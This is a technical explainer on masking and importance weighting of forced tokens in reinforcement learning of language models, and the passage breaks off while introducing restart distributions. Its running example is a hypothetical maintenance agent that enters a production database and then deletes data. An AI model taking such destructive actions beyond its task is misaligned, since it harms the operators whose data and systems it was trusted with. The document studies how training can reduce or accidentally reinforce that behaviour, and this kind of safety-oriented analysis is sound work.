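# Loss masking and importance weighting of forced tokens in reinforcement learning of language models

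## What are forced tokens, and what does the ordinary update assume about them?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the outcome, and adjusting the system so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Developers use it on large language models that have already learned to predict text, mostly to make them better at mathematics, programming and tool use, and sometimes to make them safer. Normally the model writes all of its output itself, but some situations that developers care about almost never come up that way. For example, an agent (a language model that carries out a task by calling software tools, step after step) might obtain write access to a company's production database only once in a thousand attempts. A developer who wants to train what the agent does next can write the opening of its output for it, restore a saved state in which it already has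 access, or raise the randomness of sampling so that it gets access more often.

Language models read and write text in tokens, units of about a word or less. A forced token is a token in the model's output that the model did not sample in the ordinary way. Training code can count a forced token like any other, mask it (leave it in the text that the model reads but give it zero weight in the loss, the quantity that training drives down), or weight it by how likely the model was to write it. These choices train different behaviour because the standard update assumes that the model sampled every token in its output.

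### The ordinary update

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) give the usual formulation of reinforcement learning for language models in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*. Each token is an action. The state is the prompt plus all the text so far, and adding a token determines the next state. A single reward for the complete text comes at the end. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, which assigns a probability to every possible next token in each state. A rollout is one complete run from prompt to end.

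Training aims to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)$, the average over all the rollouts that the policy might produce, each counted by its probability. The reward itself offers nothing to differentiate (a test suite passes or it doesn't), but the probabilities depend smoothly on the weights. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and the log-probability of a rollout is a sum over its tokens, so the gradient of $J$ comes out as

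$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

Here $\tau$ is a rollout, $s_t$ the state at step $t$ and $a_t$ the token at that step. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make that token more likely. The size of $A_t$ sets how far to move them, and its sign determines whether the token becomes more or less likely.

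The simplest version of this rule, REINFORCE, uses the reward of the whole rollout as $A_t$. This gives a gradient that is correct on average but noisy. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the update never pushes a token down, and only the differences between the pushes carry information. Subtracting a baseline from the reward helps a great deal. It leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the token in question, because the policy's probabilities always add up to one and a constant push on all of them cancels out. The reward minus the baseline is the advantage. *Branching Policy Optimization* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact form, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $V(s)$ is the expected reward from state $s$ and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward after taking action $a$ there.

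Nobody knows $V$ exactly for a language model. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), long the common algorithm, trains a second network to estimate it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which needs less compute. GRPO samples several outputs for the same question, 64 in the paper's experiments, and uses their mean reward as the baseline, called the group baseline. Every token in an output receives the same advantage, so the update encourages or discourages good and bad steps in a rollout equally.

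GRPO also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and each output's contribution by its length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) finds that the first division gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all outputs score alike, and that the second gives long wrong answers a lighter penalty per token than short ones. Its corrected variant drops both divisions and uses only the reward minus the group mean. This still makes the gradient slightly too small, because each rollout's own reward is part of the mean. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) derives, for pass-or-fail rewards, that the expected gradient from a group of $G$ rollouts is $(G-1)/G$ times the true one. With eight rollouts, the expected gradient is therefore an eighth too small, but its direction is correct.

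### Where the tokens come from

The ordinary update assumes that rollouts are sampled from the policy being updated, which is written as $\tau \sim \pi_\theta$ under the expectation sign. The training code doesn't multiply a token's term by the token's probability, because sampling already gives it the right weight. A token that the policy writes once in a thousand times appears in the loss once in a thousand times. If that token is forced into every rollout, it appears a thousand times too often.

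The standard repair is the importance ratio,

$$r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{b(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $b$ is the behaviour distribution, the one that in fact produced the token. Multiplying each term by $r_t$ undoes the error in frequency: a token that $b$ produces ten times too often gets a tenth of the weight. This works only if $b$ gives some probability to everything that the policy might do, since no weight can restore an action that never appears in the data.

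The ratio for a token corrects only for the choice at that token. How often a rollout reaches that point depends on the earlier tokens, so Zhang and colleagues multiply the ratios of all tokens up to and including the current one. The prefix ratio is the part of that product that comes from the earlier tokens.

Ratios appear in ordinary training too, because developers often take several update steps on one batch of rollouts, and after the first step the weights no longer match the ones that generated the text. These ratios stay close to 1, and PPO and GRPO clip them, which removes a token's gradient once its ratio has moved too far in the direction that the advantage favours. (Small numerical differences between the generation and training software also move the ratios away from 1.) Training code commonly computes the denominator by running the slightly older model over the finished text,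 which produces a number for any text without raising an error. For a forced token, that number is the probability that the older policy would have given to the token, so the ratio is 1 at the first update step regardless of how the token got there.

### An agent and a database

For example, an agent doing routine maintenance can either enter the production database or stay out. If it enters, it then either stops without doing damage or deletes data. Each decision counts as a single token. The token "enter" is the entry step. It puts the agent in the danger state, where a harmful outcome is close.

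| What happens | Probability | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Stays out | 0.999 | 1 |
| Enters, then stops | 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.0003 | 0.5 |
| Enters, then deletes data | 0.001 × 0.7 = 0.0007 | 0 |

The return is the total reward of the rollout. In the danger state, where the agent is inside the database, the expected return is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.15. At the start, it is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0.15 = 0.99915.

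Let the policy have just two adjustable numbers. A logit is the raw score that a model gives to an option before converting scores into probabilities. The logit $u$ belongs to "enter" and gives $p = 1/(1+e^{-u}) = 0.001$; the logit $v$ belongs to "stop" and gives $q = 1/(1+e^{-v}) = 0.3$. In a real network the two decisions share weights, so training one can shift the other. Separate logits leave that effect out, and in exchange the gradients fit on two lines. The expected return is

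$$J = (1-p) + 0.5\,p\,q,$$

and since the derivative of $p$ with respect to $u$ is $p(1-p)$, and likewise for $q$ and $v$,

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial u} = p(1-p)(0.5q - 1) = 0.001 \times 0.999 \times (-0.85) \approx -0.00085,$$

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial v} = 0.5\,p\,q(1-q) = 0.5 \times 0.001 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.000105.$$

These are the true gradients, and any treatment of forced tokens should be judged against them if the aim is to improve the agent as it ordinarily behaves. They point towards entering the database less and stopping more, and the gradient for entering is about eight times the size of the gradient for stopping. Both contain the factor 0.001 because the agent is seldom in the database. Among rollouts that are already inside it, the gradient for "stop" is 0.105, a thousand times larger than the gradient over all rollouts.

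The policy-gradient formula gives the same result, although a single rollout can be misleading. With exact advantages, "enter" has 0.15 − 0.99915 = −0.84915, "stop" has 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35, and "delete" has 0 − 0.15 = −0.15. A group baseline, however, is a single value for the whole prompt, here about 0.999. With that baseline, a rollout that enters and then stops has an advantage of about −0.5, so the update makes stopping less likely. A rollout that enters and then deletes has an advantage of about −1, so the update makes deleting less likely and therefore stopping more likely. The average push on the "stop" logit over the two outcomes is 0.3 × 0.7 × (−0.499) + 0.7 × (−0.3) × (−0.999), or 0.105 again. The policy therefore learns to stop, but only from the average over many visits.

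Ordinary sampling produces very few rollouts that enter the danger state. The agent enters it once in 1,000 rollouts on average, so a batch of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no entry. A rollout that enters and then stops occurs about once in 3,300. With groups of eight, 99.2% contain only rollouts that stayed out and earned 1. Every advantage in such a group is zero, so the group contributes no gradient. Even with groups of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, about 94% would contain no entry. Groups with identical rewards are also common on tasks without a rare event. Zhai and Wang (2026), in *Selective Rollout*, found that 39 of 100 groups on ALFWorld, a simulated household in text, had identical rewards. In 25 of these groups every rollout failed, and in 14 every rollout succeeded.

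GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the problem worse in this example. Suppose one agent of eight enters and the other seven earn 1. The entrant's normalised advantage is then $-\sqrt{7} \approx -2.65$ whether it stopped or deleted data, because the division exactly cancels the difference between a return of 0.5 and a return of 0. Such a group still discourages entry, but on average it leaves the "stop" logit unchanged. About one group in 36,000 has two or more entries, where the outcomes could differ. The plain difference, without the division, avoids this problem and is the sensible version to use in calculations.

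*Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same obstacle where the rare event is a success, on mathematics problems that a model almost never solves. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, a correct solution takes $1/p$ samples on average, and until one appears, subtracting the group baseline leaves no learning signal. The method does this sampling once, then starts new attempts from the opening of the correct solution. Forcing an agent into the database saves sampling in the same way. A thousand rollouts that begin inside the database give about 300 stops and 700 deletions to learn from, whereas a thousand ordinary rollouts enter it only once.

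### Three ways of forcing

The most direct source of forced tokens is prefilled text. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) insert unsafe reasoning at the start of the model's chain of thought, the working it writes before its answer. This reasoning comes from another model with weak safety training. For harmless requests, they instead insert reasoning from an overcautious model. The policy then generates the rest itself and earns a high reward only if its continuation departs from the inserted reasoning. Before this training, inserting the first 200 words of a much less safe model's reasoning on 313 harmful prompts lowered a 32-billion-parameter model's share of safe answers from 72.2% to 35.1%.

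The behaviour probability $b$ of prefilled text depends on who wrote it. If a developer writes one fixed text, $b$ is 1 for each inserted token and 0 for any other token in its place. In the database example, a prefilled "enter" has the ratio 0.001/1 = 0.001, while "stay out" has a behaviour probability of zero, so those rollouts give no information about staying out. If another model wrote the text, $b$ is that model's probability for it under the prompt and sampling settings used to generate it, and computing the ratio requires a record of $b$ or a way to recompute it. Peng and colleagues don't need $b$ for the inserted text, because their importance ratios and loss begin at the first token after it. Setlur and colleagues also mask the prefix.

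A second way is to return to a saved state. For an agent this means restoring its surroundings as well as its text, since the transcript may mention an installed package that another machine lacks. He and colleagues describe two steps, taking a snapshot of the sandbox (the isolated computer in which the agent works) and restoring it, and they require the restored state to behave, in distribution, like the original. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) saves the whole filesystem and the agent's context after every turn, so that a failed attempt at a long programming task can resume from any turn. Some environments have no snapshot function. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) restores stored states in Minesweeper and Sokoban, but in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld it resets the task and replays the recorded actions, which works only if the same actions always lead to the same result.

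The behaviour probability $b$ of a replayed token is easy to confuse with the probability the token had when the policy first wrote it. The policy first wrote "enter" with probability 0.001, and that number may well be the one in the log. The developer then picked this rollout out of a thousand because it had entered. If half of the new batch starts from the restored state, "enter" occurs in about half of all rollouts, so $b$ is about 0.5 and the ratio is about 0.002. The selection rule determines $b$, which can be calculated if the rule is simple.

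When the rule for forcing tokens is elaborate, one probably cannot compute a true importance weight for them. When both initial attempts at a task fail, *SPROUT* has the model review the failures, with the test results in view, and choose where to resume. The model then writes a first turn for the new attempt, and a judge filters the candidates. The learner later sees that turn without the review. Liu and colleagues still compute a ratio from the probabilities that the policy gives to the turn without the review, but they state that for these branches it is not an importance weight with respect to the procedure that generated the sample. In a test of the search procedure with GPT-5.6 Luna, resuming from the chosen checkpoints without the injected turn cut the share of solved tasks from 85.8% to 49.6%.

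Raised temperature, the third way, is the gentlest and the only one with an exact behaviour probability at every token. A sampler at temperature $T$ divides all logits $z$ by $T$ before converting them to probabilities, so that

$$b(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a/T}}{\sum_{a'} e^{z_{a'}/T}}.$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution and makes improbable tokens more likely. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) notes that at any temperature other than 1, the rollouts no longer come from the policy itself. In the database example, $T = 2$ raises the chance of entering from 0.001 to 0.031. The ratio is then 0.033 for "enter" and 1.03 for "stay out". Both options keep some probability, so the condition for reweighting holds, but 97% of rollouts still stay outside. Unless the sampler returns to $T = 1$ after entry, the higher temperature also raises the chance of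 stopping once inside from 0.3 to 0.40, so the token for that decision needs its own ratio.

### Forced tokens and tool outputs

An agent's transcript contains another kind of text that the policy did not write, such as search results, error messages, and rows from a table. Masking this text is settled practice. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to query databases, keeps the returned rows in the context so that later turns can use them. It excludes them from the importance ratio and the loss so that the model does not learn to recite database contents. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, gives the general rule that the loss covers only the tokens that the policy produced.

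The argument for that rule does not apply to forced tokens, although its literal wording covers them. A tool output is not the policy's action, and the probability that the database returns a given row for a given query does not depend on $\theta$. The true gradient therefore has no term for that text, and masking it loses nothing. A forced token stands at a position where the policy would have acted. The policy has its own probability of generating "enter", 0.001, and the true gradient has a term for that decision, the −0.00085 that makes entry rarer. It therefore makes sense to assign blame for entering even in a rollout where a developer typed the word, because the same policy will sometimes generate it unaided. Masking the token removes the blame from that rollout, and leaving it in at full weight counts the blame a thousand times too often.

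Whether a token is forced depends on its position in the transcript, not on how dangerous the situation is. If the developer grants database access in the prompt, the agent starts in a dangerous situation, but no tokens are forced and the ordinary update applies to everything the agent writes. If the developer instead writes the agent's request for access into the transcript, that request is forced, and the server's reply is a tool output.

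## What happens when forced tokens stay in the loss?

If training code has no special rule for forced tokens, it assigns them their rollout's advantage, as it does for every other token. Over a whole group, the resulting updates to the probability of a forced "enter" may cancel out, go in the wrong direction, or go in the right direction but be hundreds of times too large, depending on which rollouts share a baseline and how the code weights them.

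### When every rollout has the same forced prefix

Suppose ten rollouts all begin with a forced "enter". Three then stop and earn 0.5, and seven delete data and earn 0. The group mean is 0.15, so three rollouts have an advantage of +0.35 and seven have −0.15:

$$3 \times 0.35 + 7 \times (-0.15) = 1.05 - 1.05 = 0.$$

The forced token follows the same prompt in all ten rollouts, so its gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{enter})$ is the same vector each time. The ten weights sum to zero, so the weighted gradients cancel exactly. The update doesn't change the probability of entering, just as if the token were masked. Inside the database, the "stop" logit still receives its usual gradient of 0.105 per rollout.

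The cancellation holds however many rollouts recover, because deviations from a mean always sum to zero. It also holds for a forced prefix of several hundred tokens. GRPO's division by the standard deviation preserves it too, since that rescales all ten advantages by the same factor. Rewarding a recovery therefore doesn't reward the entry that came before it in this arrangement, but small changes to the training code can make it do so.

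The original form of GRPO divides each rollout's contribution by its length. If recoveries take 100 tokens and deletions take 300, the weights on "enter" become

$$\frac{3 \times 0.35}{100} - \frac{7 \times 0.15}{300} = 0.0105 - 0.0035 = +0.007.$$

The update now makes entering more likely, only because an agent that stops writes less than one that carries on. The average push on the entry logit over the ten rollouts is +0.0007. Ordinary sampling with the same lengths and the same division would give about −0.0000038, so the push from the forced group is roughly 180 times as large and in the opposite direction. If recoveries were the longer rollouts, the error would make entering less likely instead. Dividing by the total number of tokens in the group, here 2,400, treats all rollouts alike and keeps the cancellation.

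Splitting the group across minibatches also breaks the cancellation. Training code often cuts a batch into minibatches and updates the model's parameters after each one. If one minibatch holds the three recoveries and two deletions, and the next holds the other five deletions, "enter" gets a total weight of +0.75 and then −0.75. The parameters change between the two, so the importance ratio is no longer 1 and the updates differ in size. With plain gradient steps at a learning rate of 0.1, the entry logit rises by 0.075 and then falls by 0.081, a small net fall of 0.006. With Adam, a common optimiser that rescales each step using running averages of past gradients, the net change also depends on the order of the minibatches and on earlier training.

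The gradients of forced prefixes with different wordings don't cancel at all. If five rollouts open with one sentence and five with another, and all three recoveries happen to follow the same sentence, the update makes that sentence more likely and the other less likely. Cancellation also depends on the baseline. PPO's value network would estimate about 0.999 for the prompt, since the agent nearly always stays out. Against that baseline, the forced "enter" has an average advantage of −0.85, and nothing offsets it.

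### Groups that mix forced and free rollouts

A developer might put forced and free rollouts into one group so that comparing them shows how much entering lowers the reward. Suppose the group has ten of each. The free rollouts all stay out and earn 1 each. As before, three of the forced rollouts earn 0.5 and the other seven earn 0. The group mean is $(10 \times 1 + 3 \times 0.5)/20 = 0.575$.

| Rollout | Number | Return | Advantage |
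|---|---|---|---|
| Free, stays out | 10 | 1 | +0.425 |
| Forced entry, then stops | 3 | 0.5 | −0.075 |
| Forced entry, then deletes data | 7 | 0 | −0.575 |

The forced "enter" has a mean advantage of 0.15 − 0.575 = −0.425. The sign is right, since entering is worse than staying out. The size is not. If a share $s$ of the group enters and everything else stays at its average, the push on the entry logit per rollout is

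$$-0.85\, s\,(1-s).$$

With $s = 0.001$, the rate at which the agent enters unaided, this formula gives the true gradient of −0.00085. With half the group forced, it gives −0.21, which is about 250 times too large. With $s = 1$, it gives zero because of the cancellation described earlier. The developer's choice of $s$ therefore determines the size of the gradient for entering, and the agent's unaided rate of entering has little effect on it.

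The continuation comes out better than the table suggests. As in ordinary groups, recoveries score below the baseline and make "stop" less likely, but the deletions outweigh them. Per forced rollout, the gradient on the "stop" logit is

$$\frac{3 \times 0.7 \times (-0.075) + 7 \times (-0.3) \times (-0.575)}{10} = 0.105,$$

the same as in the all-forced group. A single small group can still mislead. If the group contains only one forced rollout and the agent recovers in it, all that the group teaches about "stop" is to do it less. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would erase even the average lesson from such groups, as it does for a lone entry in ordinary sampling.

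### Negative updates on unlikely tokens

The example has two options at each decision, so making "enter" less likely can only make "stay out" more likely. A real model chooses among many thousands of tokens, and the probability taken from one of them doesn't spread evenly over the rest. A negative update of strength $\eta$ on token $y$ changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_y = -\eta\,(1-\pi_y), \qquad \Delta z_i = +\eta\,\pi_i \ \text{ for every other token } i.$$

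Every other logit rises in proportion to that token's own probability. The favourite rises most, and the remaining tokens lose ground to it.

Suppose the 0.999 probability of staying out consists of 0.80 for running the usual script, 0.15 for reading the log and 0.049 for asking a colleague for permission. One large negative step on "enter", with $\eta = 1$, cuts its probability from 0.001 to 0.0002. The same step raises the usual script to 0.89, lowers reading the log to 0.087 and cuts asking for permission roughly in half, to 0.026. Less than 0.001 of the usual script's gain comes from "enter", and the rest comes from reading the log and asking for permission, which nobody meant to discourage.

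According to *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025), Ren and Sutherland derived this redistribution in 2025 for a single update. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls it the squeezing effect and names GRPO among the methods with negative gradients. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected response, and *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces the effect in DPO to "easy negatives", rejected responses for which the loss is already small. DPO's gradient contains a factor that shrinks in such cases, though often not by enough. A forced token at full weight has no such factor, and the push does not weaken as the token becomes rarer because the term $1-\pi_y$ approaches 1.

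In ordinary training, a token with probability 0.001 seldom appears, so it seldom receives a negative update. Forcing it into half of all rollouts exposes it to negative updates much more often. The free rollouts in the mixed group don't offset these updates, because they all have the same advantage of +0.425, and equally weighted updates on tokens that the policy sampled itself cancel on average.

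It is less clear how far this carries over to a full training run. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* warns that the one-step analysis can mislead, because positive updates elsewhere in training may change where the probability ends up. Still, the arithmetic gives a developer who punishes a forced entry a reason to check what else the agent stops doing, as well as whether it still enters.

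### Search agents and retrieved text

Direct comparisons of masking inserted text with leaving it in the loss come from search agents, which are language models that send queries and read the returned documents. *Search-R1* (2025) finds that masking retrieved text gives more stable training and better results on base models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. *ZeroSearch* (2025) replaces the search engine with a language model that imitates one. In its tests, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model averages 36.07 over seven question-answering benchmarks with masking and 34.53 without. The model scores about two to three points higher with masking on five of the benchmarks and the same on the other two.

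These comparisons concern tool text, which doesn't belong in the loss. Leaving it in adds an error that doesn't cancel within a group, because each rollout sends its own queries and gets different documents back. The results therefore support masking tool outputs, but they provide little evidence on whether to mask forced actions, which the policy might have chosen itself.

### Corrections that the policy should learn

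Developers sometimes insert text because the policy should have written it. Masking that text would discard part of what the policy should learn. Three recent methods keep such text in the loss but treat its tokens differently from ordinary ones.

In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) introduce LUFFY, which groups one solution by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 with seven rollouts by the policy for each mathematics problem. The baseline is the mean reward of all eight. They use only solutions that an automatic checker accepts, so the inserted one always earns a reward of 1. If the policy solves the problem in $k$ of its seven attempts, the inserted solution has an advantage of $(7-k)/8$. This advantage falls from 0.875 when every attempt fails to zero when every attempt succeeds, so the imitation fades out as the policy improves.

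The importance ratio for an R1 token should have R1's probability as its denominator. Yan and colleagues set that denominator to 1, partly because the two models divide text into tokens differently. The ratio is then simply the policy's own probability $\pi$ for the token, and a token with probability 0.001 gets a thousandth of the normal weight. They found that the policy reinforced the parts of the solution that it already considered likely and ignored the unfamiliar parts. Its entropy, a measure of how varied its output is, collapsed much faster than in ordinary training. Their remedy replaces the ratio $\pi$ in the objective with

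$$f(\pi) = \frac{\pi}{\pi + \gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 0.1.$$

Differentiating this gives each token's log-probability gradient a weight of $\gamma\pi/(\pi+\gamma)^2$. With $\gamma = 0.1$, a token with probability 0.001 gets a weight of 0.0098, nearly ten times as much as before. A token with probability 0.1 gets the maximum weight, 0.25, and the weight of a token with probability 0.9 falls from 0.9 to 0.09. The emphasis moves to tokens with low but not negligible probability under the policy. Setlur and colleagues, who reproduced LUFFY as a baseline for their own method, also chose $\gamma = 0.1$ after trying 0.01 and 0.2.

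Inserting correct solutions can lower a model's scores if they are given the wrong weight. On six mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 45.5 after ordinary reinforcement learning. Adding the inserted solutions with the plain ratio lowered the average to 44.4. The shaped ratio raised it to 47.8, and also removing PPO's clipping from the policy's own rollouts raised it to 50.1. Neither change helped without the inserted solutions, and shaping alone lowered the average for ordinary training to 42.0. Yan and colleagues also tried plain imitation, with a supervised loss on the R1 solution alongside reinforcement learning on the other seven rollouts. This is close to leaving the inserted text in at full weight with a fixed positive advantage, and it scored only 40.1.

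### Short corrections and a separate baseline

*MINTRL* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) inserts much less text. The policy writes a mathematics solution in chunks of 512 tokens, and another model reviews up to four of them. If the reviewer finds an error, it discards everything from the first wrong step onwards and writes up to 64 replacement tokens. The policy then continues from there. Each prompt gets eight free rollouts, which allow no corrections, and eight that do allow them. The baseline is the mean reward of the free rollouts only.

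In the database example, that baseline would be about 1 instead of 0.575. Free rollouts that stay out would have an advantage of about zero, so the forced rollouts would no longer inflate the advantage of ordinary behaviour. The forced "enter" would have a mean advantage of −0.85, which is correct for that decision, but it would still appear far too often.

Chen, Tao and colleagues avoid the importance ratio because ratios can accumulate over a long rollout and become unstable. They minimise a squared error instead. For a prompt $x$ and a rollout $y$ with advantage $A$, the loss is

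$$\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - A\Big)^2,$$

where $\pi_t$ is the policy before the update. The loss is zero when the log-probability of the rollout has changed by $A/\beta$. No behaviour distribution appears in it, so the training code need not know who wrote which token. At the first step, however, the logarithm is zero, and the gradient has the same direction as an ordinary policy gradient with the inserted tokens at full weight. The regression removes the need to compute $b$. It doesn't remove the error in frequency.

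One variant, called Const, replaces the reference $\log \pi_t$ for inserted tokens with a constant $\kappa$, set to −0.2 for mathematics, which corresponds to a probability of 0.82. A rollout with unlikely insertions then starts below its reference, so the loss raises its probability even if its advantage is zero. This deliberately biases training towards learning the correction. With $\beta = 0.001$, as in the experiments, a 64-token correction whose tokens have a probability of 0.05 each adds about 0.18 to the effective advantage of the whole rollout.

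The bias helped weak policies most. A 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 17.7 on three mathematics competitions after GRPO, 29.6 with the policy's own probabilities as the reference (the Proxy variant) and 35.5 with Const. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 52.7 with GRPO, 51.2 with Proxy and 55.7 with Const. When a stronger 4-billion-parameter model corrected itself using a private solution plan, Proxy did best at 52.3, followed by Const at 48.5 and GRPO at 47.3. Chen, Tao and colleagues suggest that this policy already gave the inserted tokens a reasonable probability and didn't need the bias.

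The gain also depended on the amount of inserted text. It peaked when insertions made up about 2–4% of the tokens, and with much more the policy did worse than with none. Neither this sweep nor the comparison of variants includes a run on the same rollouts with the corrections masked, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from learning the inserted words and how much from practising what comes after them.

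### Filtering corrections by how likely they are

*Rollout-Time Intervention* (RTI; Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applies corrections to agents that use tools. RTI intervenes only when all eight rollouts of a task fail and the group would otherwise give no gradient. The policy model itself also serves as a validator, which looks for a critical mistake with the grading criteria in view; a corrector, which rewrites the faulty step; and a verifier, which rejects rewrites that reveal the criteria or don't follow from what the agent could have known. If the corrected rollout succeeds, it replaces one of the eight failures. Its normalised advantage in the group is then +2.65, equal in size and opposite in sign to that of the lone entry into the database.

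A corrected step must also have a perplexity of at most 5 under the ordinary prompt. To check this, the training code removes the extra instructions and computes the probability of each token in the step. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of these probabilities, so the mean must be at least 0.2.

Each token that passes is weighted by its probability under the correction prompt divided by its probability under the ordinary prompt, limited to between 0.8 and 1.2. This is the inverse of the usual importance ratio. It gives more weight to tokens that the correction prompt made more likely, because those tokens carry the correction. Text returned by tools stays masked.

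The ablations used an 8-billion-parameter model on two tasks: planning routes with a map service and handling simulated support requests for a telephone company. The figures are single-attempt success rates, in per cent.

| Training | Navigation | Telecom |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without interventions | 35.3 | 36.8 |
| RTI | 57.3 | 61.4 |
| RTI without the verifier | 26.0 | 38.6 |
| RTI without the perplexity limit | 50.0 | 54.4 |
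| RTI without the token weights | 55.3 | 60.5 |

Most of the benefit depends on which corrections enter the batch. Without the verifier, performance on navigation fell below that of plain GRPO, which Chen, Ding and colleagues attribute to corrections that leaked the answer or that the policy couldn't learn from. The token weights changed single-attempt success by at most two points, which is weak evidence of an effect on test sets of 150 and 114 tasks. They mattered more for consistency. The agent solved 31.6% of support tasks four times out of four with the weights and 20.2% without them. Limits of 3 and 20 both worked worse than 5, and 20 gave the most erratic training.

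Using a stronger model to make the corrections did not reliably improve learning. Chen, Ding and colleagues found that a 9-billion-parameter policy learned less from a 397-billion-parameter model's corrections than from its own. Chen, Tao and colleagues tried a stronger reviewer from another model family, which improved results in some settings and worsened them in others. Both groups attribute their results to the difficulty of learning from text that is less like what the policy itself generates.

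### Why hazardous insertions are different

These methods aim to make the policy write the inserted text, and they succeed. Yan and colleagues used the BLEU score, which counts shared word sequences, to measure how closely a model's answers overlapped with R1's solutions. The score was 8.8 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 44.8 after LUFFY. For the database agent, the equivalent success would be entering more often.

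Selecting for good outcomes makes this worse. RTI adds a corrected rollout only if it succeeds, which makes sense when the inserted step caused the success. After a forced entry, a good outcome happens despite the inserted step. Suppose the agent's seven free rollouts on a difficult task all earn 0, and an eighth rollout with a forced entry ends in a stop and earns 0.5. The eighth rollout then has an advantage of +0.44. If the forced token is in the loss, the update trains the agent to enter the database when a task is going badly.

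The special weights in LUFFY (a shaped ratio), Const (a constant reference) and RTI (an inverted ratio) all strengthen the learning of text to which the policy assigns low probability. This corrects a defect when the text is a missing step in a proof. But when the text has the model enter a production database, the low probability is a safety property that the developer wants to keep.

RTI's perplexity limit would not reliably keep out hazardous text either. When the request is the single token "enter", its perplexity is 1,000, which exceeds the limit. In a real transcript, the request would be a tool call of perhaps twenty tokens, only one of which carries the decision. If that token has a probability of 0.001 and the nineteen routine tokens have 0.9 each, the perplexity of the whole call is about 1.6, well under the limit.

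LUFFY's advantage for the inserted solution shrinks to zero as the policy improves, but a hazardous insertion that gets a negative advantage can keep it. In the mixed database group, an agent that has learned to stop every time still earns only 0.5 after a forced entry, while the free rollouts earn 1. The forced "enter" therefore keeps an advantage of −0.25 however well the agent behaves. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* points out that the standard objective for negative learning has no lower bound and specifies no target. The entry logit would keep falling for as long as the forced rollouts continued, and the squeezing effect would act on the other options at every step. A developer who wants to penalise the entry needs to choose the size of the penalty, because the share of forced rollouts in the group will otherwise set it.

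## What objective is left when forced tokens are masked?

Masking removes the forced token's term from the loss, so there is no penalty to choose. The remaining terms give the exact policy gradient of a different objective, the expected reward of a policy that starts in the forced state.

### Starting inside the database

Let $x$ be the prompt and $f$ the forced text, so that the policy takes over in the state $s_f = (x, f)$. It writes a continuation $y$ and earns a reward $R$. Its expected reward from that point is

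$$V_\theta(s_f) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid s_f)\, R(x, f, y).$$

The gradient follows in the same way as for the ordinary objective, with the continuation in place of the whole rollout:

$$\nabla_\theta V_\theta(s_f) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_f)}\Big[\sum_{t > |f|} A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

This is the masked update. The sum starts after the last forced token because the probability of $f$ does not appear in $V_\theta(s_f)$. The forced text acts as a prompt, so it doesn't matter who wrote it or how unlikely the policy was to write it. The policy sampled every token that is still in the loss, so forcing creates no need for an importance ratio.

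After a forced "enter", the database agent's expected return is $0.5q$. The masked update therefore gives the "stop" logit the full 0.105, a thousand times its true gradient, and gives the "enter" logit nothing.

A developer can also mix the two kinds of start, for example by beginning half of the rollouts inside the database and half at the prompt, each half with its own baseline. The average gradient per rollout is then 0.053 for "stop" and −0.00042 for "enter". This mixture puts about 124 times as much gradient on stopping as on entering, whereas the ordinary objective puts eight times as much on entering as on stopping. The mixture's weighting would be right for an agent that began half of its tasks inside the database.

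With many prefixes, the objective is the average of $V_\theta(s_f)$ over the distribution the developer draws them from. The gradient is exact if that distribution stays fixed, but some methods change it during training. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes its prefixes from the current policy's attempts at programming and mathematics tasks. When one or two of eight attempts succeed, it starts new attempts from the opening of a successful one, and when six or seven succeed, it starts them from the opening of a failed one. It adjusts the length of these openings to keep the pass rate near 50%. Each update follows the correct gradient for the current mix of starting states, but that mix changes as the policy improves, so no single objective describes the whole run.

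### Restart distributions

Researchers studied this change of objective long before anyone applied reinforcement learning to language models. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, considered a learner that can begin in states drawn from a distribution $\mu$ of the developer's choice, which they called a restart distribution. The ordinary starting distribution is $D$. They wrote the two objectives as

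$$\eta_D(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}[V_\pi(s)], \qquad \eta_\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mu}[V_\pi(s)].$$

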